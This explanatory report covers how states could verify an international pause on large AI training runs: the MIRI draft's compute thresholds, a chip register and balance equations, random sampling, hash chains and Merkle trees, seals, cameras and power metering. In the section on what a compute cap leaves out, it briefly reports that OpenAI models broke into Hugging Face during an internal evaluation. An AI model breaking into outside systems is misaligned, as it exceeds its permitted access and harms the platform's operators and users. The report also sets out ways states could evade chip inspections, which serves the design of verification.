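# Verifying a compute-based AI training pause: inspectors, monitoring equipment and the compute ledger

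## What a training pause limits and what must be verified

A compute-based training pause is an agreement between states to stop training AI systems with more than a fixed amount of computation. Existing systems could stay in use. The researchers who propose such a pause fear that larger training runs will produce AI that people cannot control. They expect the parties to be rivals, so each government would want proof that the others had stopped too. No such agreement exists, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California.

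### Training, inference and AI chips

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Training sets the parameters by running examples through the model, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this until the developer stops. Pre-training, the first and usually the most expensive stage, uses enormous general collections of text and other data. Post-training then adjusts the same parameters further, for instance to make the model follow instructions, or to make it better at programming by rewarding successful attempts. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question, and it leaves the parameters unchanged.

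Training and inference both consist of simple arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. An office computer does far too few of these per second to train a large model, so developers use AI chips, which do a great many at once. Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, and computing capacity is often measured against its H100. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic (each number takes up 16 binary digits), and a chip with twice that speed counts as two H100-equivalents.

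Data centres house the chips and supply them with electricity, cooling and the fast cables they need to exchange results constantly during a large training run. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who has co-written a proposal for a pause, gives the example of such a data centre as the Stargate facility in Texas, where OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

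Most AI chips can both train models and run them. A data center full of H100s may be answering customers' questions, which a pause would allow, or training a forbidden model, and the two look alike from outside the building.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

The size of a training run is the total number of operations that go into it:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation × seconds

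Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always below one because chips stand idle while data arrive from memory or other chips. For a competently managed run, 40% is a reasonable assumption.

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Many of those models are already public, and nobody can stop people from running copies they have downloaded. But Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to stop anyone from substantially improving the models.

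A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs permission. The developer must report it beforehand and provide the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China, both physically at the site, must then approve it in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. The draft allows for exceptions, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology. The treaty's technical body can change the thresholds, but either the United States or China can veto a change.

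Under a separate rule, states must declare every cluster of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, and open it to monitoring. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work on a task together, or if their servers are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than any ordinary internet connection. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would therefore have to be declared and monitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

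The draft also specifies how to count operations. H100s run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a developer might argue that an 8-bit operation should count as only half an operation. The draft rules this out by using either the 16-bit equivalent or the plain number of operations, whichever is higher.

These limits are well below the training compute developers were already using when Scher and colleagues wrote. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, three and five times the ban threshold. By their count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. The leading models of late 2026 can only be compared more roughly, because developers often don't publish the figures. By the formula, 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation for three months perform about 3 × 10^26 operations,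 300 times the ban threshold. The draft would therefore cut training compute below its present level rather than freeze it there. Scher and colleagues compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped ships they already had.

The proposed compute limit is so low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because training methods improve, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year.

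### What the limits mean in chips and days

The formula turns each limit into a number of chips and a length of time. The figures below assume H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Size of run | Rule in the MIRI draft | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | approval and monitoring above this | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | ban above this on post-training older models | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
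| 10^24 FLOP | ban above this on all training | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |

For example, sixteen chips, each rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second and running at 40% utilisation, perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 operations takes about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, and a run of 10^24 takes a hundred times as long.

Scher and colleagues estimate shorter times of "around one week" for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. They assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which is as fast as 16-bit arithmetic at the chips' theoretical peak. They call this realistic but optimistic. It is the more cautious assumption for someone designing inspections, because it allows for a cheat with good engineering skills.

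Of the four factors in the formula, only the number of chips is of much use to an inspector. The chip's design fixes its peak speed. Utilisation can at best rise from 40% towards 100%, a gain of two and a half times. A cheater can train for longer, but a model that takes five years to train will be obsolete when it is ready. The number of chips, however, can differ by a factor of thousands between owners, and inspectors can count them.

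The right-hand column shows that the owner of a large declared data centre could exceed every threshold in the draft in less than a day. An inspector who came once a month and found all the chips in place would not learn how they had been used since the last visit, so the draft provides for continuous verification at declared sites.

The left-hand column also has a weak spot. Sixteen H100s are exempt from declaration, yet they could reach the compute threshold for the post-training ban in six months, or in about ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions. The post-training would be illegal, but monitoring declared chips would not reveal it. The draft mentions that the exemption might have to be cut to eight H100-equivalents, which would only double the time needed.

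### Three claims to check

To check whether another government is keeping to such limits, a government has to establish that all the declared chips are present, that none are being used for prohibited training, and that no significant stock of chips is undeclared.

Presence is the simplest of these to understand, but the tolerances are tight. Suppose a state declares 100,000 H100s and 1,000 of them go missing. An auditor doing an ordinary stock-take might attribute this one per cent loss to breakages and clerical error, but the missing chips could complete a banned run in a month if installed somewhere else.

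Counting chips can confirm that they are where they should be, but not how they are being used. If the owner says that they are serving customers, the inspector has to check this without reading the customers' messages or taking the owner's trade secrets. The evidence has to come from the workload itself, or from things that vary with it, such as the traffic between chips.

Inspectors looking for undeclared chips have no known site to visit or owner to question. They can never prove that no hidden data centre exists; they can only search well enough to make one unlikely. How thorough the search must be depends on how many hidden chips would be significant. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total. By the formula, about 80 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is enough to break the ban.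 Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably also fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, a range that includes the 80 chips needed to break the ban.

Other advocates of a pause are more reassuring. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group that favours a pause built into chips concede that training a small model on a single computer may be undetectable. But they argue that to get significantly beyond GPT-6 Astra, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to disguise what all of them were doing throughout.

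The two estimates are compatible because they concern different violations. A run just above 10^24 FLOP would violate the MIRI draft, but with 2025 methods it would produce a model weaker than some that anyone can download. A run that advances the frontier is far larger and far harder to hide. A low limit gives early warning and leaves a margin in case training methods improve, but it requires inspectors to detect much smaller runs.

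### Why compute, and what a compute limit leaves out

People fear dangerous capabilities, so limiting capability would be more direct than limiting compute, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer it. Their difficulty is that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so an inspector could establish a breach only once the dangerous model existed.

Measuring capability afterwards is also difficult. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 an adjustable limit on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, which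 makes their figures hard to compare. Two governments that distrust each other could hardly base a treaty on scores that companies in one country cannot yet compare.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, nevertheless prefers capability thresholds. In an essay from the same day, he considered how US law could slow the most powerful models. He chose a ban on training and deploying models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards, rather than a limit on the computing power that companies devote to extending capabilities. This makes sense for a national regulator, which can order a company to hand over a model for testing. A foreign government has no such power, so a compute limit has an advantage for it because much of the evidence is physical.

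Research is even harder to police. The MIRI draft restricts it because better algorithms would undermine a cap on compute, but checking compliance depends on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work covering perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of specialists. A new training method may fit on a few pages, whereas a large training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers, and the biggest sites can be identified by their size and electricity consumption.

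Anthropic has been less confident about this. In June 2026, the company compared a pause with nuclear arms control and judged the pause harder because training is far easier to hide than a missile silo, as The New Indian Express' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* reported. A satellite can pick out a large data centre about as well as a silo, but Anthropic is right that the training itself is easier to hide, because a data centre has other uses and a silo has only one.

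Even a perfectly verified cap on training would not restrict the use of models that already exist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal evaluation. No limit on new training runs would have prevented the attack, because it happened while the models were in use. A cap also does not cover methods that get better answers from a finished model without changing its parameters, such as clever prompting or letting it compute for longer. And it would fail against a future kind of AI that needed little computation.

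Scher and colleagues concede most of this. They thought their scheme would be sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but not once someone had trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm when used or automate much of AI research. Governments would then have to control inference as well, which would require more intrusive inspection. The second condition looks closer than it did. In autumn 2026 the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An estimate for one company does not establish that the condition has been met, but governments would need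 to review a treaty based on 2025 assumptions before signing it.

### Where the politics stands

Support for slowing down grew during 2026, mostly among AI companies. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI developers, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement urging the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The statement did not call for a pause, and some signatories wrote that they were unsure what the tools should be.

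In September Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that development needed to slow. President Trump opposed a slowdown. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes the agreements between rival powers that Amodei had in mind. The easiest was a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Tests before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

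Later that month the United States and China agreed to hold what Washington calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue. It was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also planned a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect them to discuss comprehensive governance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) summarizes it as the warning channel and an exchange of practices for testing models and keeping them under human control. The agenda does not include a cap on training compute, and neither government had accepted one by early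 December 2026.

In the United States, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits in September. The accord has no legal force, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. On 3 December, the signatories agreed on a timetable that includes hiring an external auditor by the end of the year, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

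Anthropic's delay in pre-training its next model is the nearest thing to an actual pause. Amodei announced the delay, of at least six weeks, on 30 November in an essay that also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A critic objected in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see when training began. Evaluators with employee-level access, which Amodei also wants, might be able to check both dates at a company that lets them in, but a government that suspects another of training in secret cannot rely on being let in.

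## The chip register: recording every chip and every transfer

Inspectors inside a data centre can count its chips, but they can't tell whether any are missing unless they know how many should be there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) makes this point about American officials who check that exported chips have stayed with their buyers. Without a record, these officials would notice only gross discrepancies, such as finding a small office where a large cluster should be.

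For a training pause, the record would be a compute ledger with two parts. The chip register lists which chips exist and where they are, along with every transfer and destruction. The use record accounts for how owners have used the chips.

Proposals use several names for these records. The MIRI draft has a "register" of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses "compute accounting" for a registry of what a data centre's chips have been doing, which corresponds to the use record. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calls the list of chips and their owners a "chip directory". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) puts owners, transfers, locations and declared purposes in a single database.

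Keeping the chip register separate from the use record is useful because they fail in different ways. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures an AI cluster's data traffic as evidence of how its chips were used, but the proposal does not cover undeclared chips. Even an excellent use record for 100,000 declared chips would not reveal another 1,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse.

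*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that chips are easier to control verifiably than data and algorithms because they are physical objects. Moving a chip leaves an empty slot, whereas a file can be copied while the original stays in place.

### The first register

Article V of the MIRI draft gives each state 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find all its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register must list each cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and its interconnects (the cables and switches that link the chips). The state must submit an updated register at least every 90 days.

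Inspectors need to know each chip's type because a newer chip may be as fast as two or more H100s. Without serial numbers, an owner could show inspectors the same chips at two sites in the same week. The interconnects show whether the chips could work together on a large training run.

Updates to the register are 90 days apart, so someone who removed a thousand H100s just after one update could finish three banned training runs of 29 days each before the next. The draft also requires separate notice of every transfer and continuous monitoring of declared sites, so it doesn't depend on the quarterly register alone.

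The parties supply the figures in the first register. Scher and colleagues would check these figures against several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server manufacturers. They expect that even classified government programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

American experience with export controls suggests that records of chip transfers would have gaps. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from companies that build servers, and others from resellers, who are numerous, often small and spread around the world. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip through this network isn't feasible. US export filings record what a company has shipped over time, not which chips are in a particular building today. The rules are stricter for foreign data centres with a special American authorisation, called Data Center Validated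 End Users, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

Mistakes in the first register are particularly harmful because later updates build on it. If a state leaves 1,000 chips out at the start, its accounts can still balance for years.

Sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents stay outside the register. The draft forbids owners from splitting a larger cluster to get below this limit, or moving small stocks between sites to avoid monitoring. States must make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales so that they notice when someone assembles a new cluster. Scher and colleagues considered registering all loose chips but decided against it, expecting few to remain after the states have catalogued the clusters. That may be optimistic, because five exempt sets of 16 add up to 80 H100s, enough for a banned run in a year. Linking the sets would create an illegal undeclared cluster, but the register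 wouldn't show it.

### Transfers, breakages and destruction

A state that wants to move AI chips must tell the treaty's technical body at least 14 days in advance, even if the chips stay in the country. The technical body must approve the move, and inspectors may watch it. If the chips cross a border, both states must agree on the route, custody and receipt with the technical body. In an emergency such as a fire, the state may move the chips first and report as soon as practicable. The technical body then checks that the transfer happened as reported.

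Each transfer should produce two entries with matching serial numbers, one from the sender and one from the recipient. If 500 chips leave one site and 480 arrive at another, investigators know which 20 are missing, when they disappeared and who was carrying them.

An owner could cheat more easily by writing off 80 working H100s as burnt out and installing them elsewhere. The draft therefore treats broken, defective and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction. Owners may destroy chips only under supervision and by approved methods, and they may not salvage or resell components without permission.

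Inspectors would also need to know roughly how many chip failures are normal. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. One centre is limited evidence, and chips that run hotter or are used more heavily may fail more often, but inspectors would have reason to ask for an explanation if a site of that size reported 5,000 failures in a year.

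### New chips from the factory

Article VI of the draft requires monitoring of new chips from fabrication until they are in a declared cluster. A factory makes many processors on one disc of silicon, called a wafer. Other factories cut the wafer into individual processors, join these to high-bandwidth memory, test the result and build it into servers. The draft covers production of the processors and the memory, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. Where monitoring isn't possible, production of AI chips has to stop.

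Starting the register at the factory helps because the chip's eventual user doesn't make the first entry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a registry where producers, sellers and resellers would report their transfers. Each advanced chip could later get a unique digital identifier, or the manufacturer could mark it physically during production.

There are few enough factories for inspectors to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors would also have to cover China's emerging supply chain. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide in 2023 that could make processors at the 14-nanometre level or finer. Cutting and packaging are less concentrated, so he wants secure transport between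 the production steps, with the most recent holder responsible for anything that goes missing.

Some of the processors on every wafer are faulty, and the proportion varies, so a factory could hide working processors by reporting them as faulty. If it did this with five processors per wafer, it would have 80 unregistered processors after 16 wafers. Inspectors would therefore have to account for the rejects and see them destroyed. Monitoring memory and packaging provides a second check, because a bare processor is useless for AI without them.

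Sales between treaty parties are approved by default, and sales to other countries are denied by default. The United States and China, as the initial members of the treaty's Executive Council, could also limit total annual chip production to prevent any state from stockpiling chips, leaving the treaty and starting a large training run.

### The chip balance

Nuclear inspectors have worked with this kind of bookkeeping for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states conclude safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains that these agreements require each state to set up and maintain its own accounting system, and describes best practice. The IAEA then checks the state's records, so it doesn't have to compile them itself.

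A guide from the Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States describes the reports in sequence. Inventory change reports record what came in and went out. A physical inventory listing records what staff found when they measured or counted the stock. The material balance report compares the two.

DOE's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry from the US Department of Energy, gives the equation for this comparison. It adds the increases during a period to the opening inventory, subtracts the decreases, and then subtracts the closing physical inventory. What remains is the "material unaccounted for". For a chip register, it helps to show destruction separately from other decreases:

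opening stock + receipts − shipments − certified destructions − closing count = chips unaccounted for

An imaginary data centre begins the year with 100,000 H100s. It receives 12,000 more, ships 3,000 to other declared sites and destroys 500 under supervision, which is close to the normal failure rate. At the end of the year, inspectors count 108,420.

100,000 + 12,000 − 3,000 − 500 − 108,420 = 80

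The missing chips are only 0.07% of the stock, but at 40% utilisation they are enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year.

Chips can be counted, which makes them easier to account for than plutonium in solution or powder. A plant that processes plutonium in those forms has to measure it, and every measurement has some error, so the balance is rarely zero. Inspectors then have to decide whether a small difference comes from measurement error or theft. For items that can be counted, DOE expects a balance of zero and treats any other result as a sign of a problem to investigate.

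Chips also have serial numbers. Inspectors can compare the list in the register with the list from the count to learn which 80 are missing, when they arrived and where they should be. The explanation may be innocent, for example that ten servers with eight chips each are away for repair and somebody forgot to enter the transfer. But the operator then has to produce those specific ten servers.

Each type of chip needs its own balance. Otherwise an owner could replace 80 new chips with 80 old ones and the balance would still be zero.

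It also assumes that the chips inspectors count are real. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already left illegally. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. If the operator of the imaginary data centre had replaced the 80 missing chips with replicas, inspectors would have counted 108,500 and the balance would have been zero.

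### How many chips to check

It takes much longer to establish that a chip is genuine than to read its label, so inspectors would normally do this only for a random sample. Suppose that a fraction f of the entries in the register is false, meaning that the chip is absent or a fake. If inspectors pick one entry at random and examine the chip, the chance that they find nothing wrong is 1 − f. If they examine n chips, the chance that they find nothing wrong with any of them is about (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore about

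1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the entries are false, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Inspectors need about the same number of checks whether the register lists 10,000 chips or a million.

This is convenient for an auditor concerned with percentages. But a fixed number of missing chips is a smaller fraction of a larger site, so it is harder to detect there. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 80 fakes, inspectors need to check about 370 chips at a site with 10,000, but about 4,000 at the imaginary site with 108,500.

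| False entries among 108,500 | Share of all entries | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,085 | 1% | about 300 |
| 80 | 0.07% | about 4,000 |
| 8 | 0.007% | about 34,000 |
| 1 | 0.001% | about 103,000 |

The figures assume that inspectors don't check the same chip twice, which makes a noticeable difference only in the larger samples. If only one chip is fake, inspectors have to examine 95% of the chips to have a 95% chance of finding it, so they might as well examine them all.

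Inspectors could spread the work over several visits. If they check a new random sample of 299 chips every month, they have a 20% chance each time of finding at least one of the 80 fakes, and a 93% chance over a year. By then, though, the 80 real chips could have completed a banned training run. A one-in-five chance of exposure every month may deter a government with a lot to lose, but it isn't enough for a rival that wants to be sure of stopping the run in time.

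The owner must not be able to guess which chips the inspectors will choose. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) proposes that inspectors pick chips by their unique identifiers and that many inspections come at random times and at short notice. Inspectors should also look for a sample of registered chips in the racks, to find any that are missing, and look up a sample of the chips in the racks in the register, to find any that the owner never declared.

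Officials can sometimes check a sample of chips without a visit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that American officials could draw serial numbers from a central registry and ask the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that arrives by the deadline was probably already in the right country, which is what matters for export controls. This check would be less useful for a pause, because an owner could retrieve a chip from a secret data centre in the same country within two days.

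Shavit uses a formula of the same type to estimate how many chips inspectors would have to examine worldwide. He assumes that chips keep tamper-resistant logs of their work, which current chips don't, and that inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. He also assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of discovering the run within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. But smaller runs require more checks. A run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would require roughly ten times as many checks and inspectors.

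### Making later changes visible

Sampling works only if the register stays fixed while inspectors are using it. Otherwise, an owner who learned which serial numbers the inspectors had drawn could change those entries. A corrupt official could also alter the record of an old transfer, and two governments could discover years later that their copies of the register differ. Cryptography can make such changes detectable, though it can't prevent them.

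The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short code. The same record always gives the same code, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different records with the same code under the functions in current use. A state can therefore give its rival the code of its register before the rival draws a sample. This code is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the register's content without revealing it. When the state later shows the register, the rival recalculates the code and checks that it matches.

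Serial numbers are fairly easy to guess, so the rival could try likely entries until one matched the code. The state should therefore add a long random number to each entry before calculating the code, and disclose that number only with the entry.

A digital signature shows who made an entry. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the sender and the recipient both sign a transfer of 500 chips, neither can later claim that it was 480, unless they can show that somebody stole their key.

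A hash chain can also protect the order of the entries. Each new entry contains a code calculated from the one before, so if someone alters entry 500, its code no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. They could try to hide this by recalculating all the later entries, but the last code would then differ from the copy that the other government has kept. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a design for tracking what companies spend on AI services, combines signed records with a hash chain, so an auditor can check a transaction's history using public keys and the chain, without trusting whoever runs the ledger. Rival governments would need to be able to check the chip register in the same way.

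A Merkle tree lets an inspector check one entry without working through thousands of others, which checking a long chain can require. The software calculates a code for every entry, joins the codes in pairs and calculates a new code for each pair, repeating this until one code is left, called the root. To prove that a particular chip is in the register, the owner discloses its entry and the neighbouring code at each level. The inspector recalculates the path upwards and checks that it ends at the agreed root. For a register of 108,500 chips, the proof needs only 17 neighbouring codes, and the inspector learns nothing about the other chips. Which entries a foreign government may read in full is still a political question.

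The internet already depends on such records. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to that site. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, created false ones for Google and other organisations. Browsers accepted them because the signatures were valid. Browser makers such as Google and Apple now require issuers to enter new certificates in public logs, which use Merkle trees and hold billions of entries. Anyone can request proof from a log that it contains a certificate, or that today's version includes all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

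A dishonest log operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. Two governments could detect this by comparing the roots of their versions every day, reading out a 64-character code over the telephone.

These logs don't establish that an entry is true. A false certificate from DigiNotar would have gone into a log with a valid signature and proof. The logs help because Google knows which certificates it has ordered and can search the logs for any others issued in its name. A chip register has a similar safeguard when independent companies handle the same chip, because the manufacturer, the carrier and the data centre would all have to give the same false account for a false entry to go unnoticed. The safeguard is much weaker if one government controls all three.

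*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that without routine and credible verification, chain-of-custody systems could become "symbolic rather than operational". A state could sign a register that omits 1,000 chips, give its rival the root and pass every cryptographic test for years. To detect the omission, someone would have to find the chips or evidence that they had been made and sold.

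## Equipment for counting, sealing and watching chips

Cryptography can show that nobody has altered the register, but inspectors still have to go to the racks and compare the chips with the entries. Between visits, they need equipment that shows whether anyone has moved the chips or switched them on. The IAEA has used seals and cameras for similar purposes in nuclear plants for decades. Power sensors used to infer what a chip is doing are much newer. Most of the published tests date from 2026, and the measurements come from single chips.

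### Identifying a chip

A serial-number reader is a barcode scanner or camera with software that looks up each number in the register. Large warehouses already use them. Inspectors can bring their own, and the owner reveals little except the layout of the room. But the reader checks only the label, so it can miss replica servers that carry labels, like those in the Super Micro indictment.

A working chip can offer better proof. Nvidia builds a secret key into each H100 so that customers can check it is genuine. An inspector could send the chip a random number, have it sign the number with its key, and check the signature against a certificate from Nvidia. A replica that doesn't work can't produce the signature. A more sophisticated fake could relay the number to the real chip in another building and return its signature, so the inspector would first have to disconnect the server from every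 network. A Chinese inspector might also hesitate to trust certificates from an American company.

Physical fingerprints avoid this dependence on the manufacturer. Tiny manufacturing differences between transistors cause some memory cells to start up as zeros and others as ones, in a pattern unique to each chip. The surface of each chip's package also has its own microscopic texture, which a camera can record. Inspectors would take these fingerprints at the first count and check them at later visits. Some smart cards already use start-up patterns. During the Cold War, American engineers developed a missile tag made of clear resin with reflective particles, whose random arrangement was very hard to copy. Fingerprinting AI chips under a treaty is still only an idea. Someone would have to test whether the start-up patterns survive years of heat, and owners would have to let inspectors run a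 small program on their chips to read them.

### Seals and cameras

A seal shows whether somebody has opened a door, but it doesn't stop them from doing so. The simplest kind at the IAEA is a loop of wire closed with a copper and brass cap, which inspectors have used since the 1960s, according to the IAEA's *small device big effect*. The cap has unique markings on the inside, so a forger can't pass off another cap from the same factory as the original. Traditionally, inspectors cut the cap off and took it to headquarters for comparison. The IAEA has since introduced a seal that they can check on the spot with a handheld device.

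Another seal, COBRA, uses a cable with many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, and a camera then records the pattern made by light shone through the cable. At the next visit, the inspector takes a second picture and compares the two. The IAEA uses about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, along with electronic seals that inspectors can read remotely.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 standard servers. With four servers to a rack and one seal on each rack's front and back doors, it would need 6,250 seals. For comparison, the IAEA verified 26,000 seals worldwide in 2023. Staff would also have to break seals constantly to replace failed chips, fans, cables and memory. Electronic seals help because facility staff can attach some of them without an inspector, and these record when they were attached.

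A seal on a server rack's door is useless if someone can take the chips out through the side. Racks are light metal frames, often with perforated doors for airflow, and are not designed to stop a government from breaking in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check each other's large-scale computing, lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design.

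Cameras cover some of this gap. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count the chips and then use cameras to show that none leave, which requires no new technology. The IAEA's cameras sit in housings that reveal tampering and have batteries that last through long power cuts. Three layers of cryptography protect the pictures, so an operator can't simply feed in an old recording. The agency maintained 1,376 cameras in 2023, and its inspectors also put seals on them.

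A camera misses whatever happens behind a ladder or in a blind spot. It also records faces, screens and cabling, which the owner may want to keep private. The parties could point cameras only at doors and aisles, and let inspectors review the pictures on site instead of sending them abroad. The treaty would also have to include the right to install such equipment. According to ESARDA's *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), the IAEA's agreement with European states lets the agency install its own surveillance equipment. It also lets the agency apply seals where the detailed arrangements for a site provide for them.

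### Scanning vehicles and containers

Anyone who gets chips past the seals and cameras still has to take them out of the building. Customs officers already X-ray lorries and containers, and American inspectors X-rayed rail cars outside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. Chips are harder to spot than missiles. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, but a single chip on its circuit board fits in a rucksack.

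Inspectors could install an X-ray scanner and a weighbridge at each loading bay, and search people and bags at the doors. A van that leaves 1,300 kilograms heavier than it arrived might be carrying ten servers, enough to hold the 80 chips missing from the chip balance. The X-ray image would also show everything else in the van, so owners would want software to hide most of it. The scanners exist, but the parties would have to test how reliably they can distinguish AI chips from other electronics. The scanners also work only at exits that the inspectors know about.

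### Power and heat: off, idle or busy

A meter on the electricity supply shows very reliably whether the machines behind it are off. At full load, 12,500 H100 servers draw close to 130 megawatts. If the meter reads zero, and no other cable or generator supplies the room, none of the servers is computing. Even ten servers would draw about 100 kilowatts, which is obvious on a meter that should read zero. The MIRI draft makes use of this in Article VII. In the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, owners must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify well enough, and inspectors or approved devices must keep confirming that the chips stay off.

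Confirming that chips are idle is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that an idle A100, an older Nvidia chip, drew from 63 watts when cold with no program loaded to 96 watts just after heavy work. At full load, an A100 draws up to 400 watts. If an owner declares 100,000 idle A100s and inspectors accept any total up to 96 watts per chip, nearly 10,000 could run at full load without exceeding the limit, provided the rest are cold. The 96-watt reading fell to 77 within seconds, so inspectors could set the limit at 77 watts per chip, measured over an hour, but about 4,000 chips could still run at full load.

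Once a site is busy, its power use gives only a rough idea of how much computing it is doing:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

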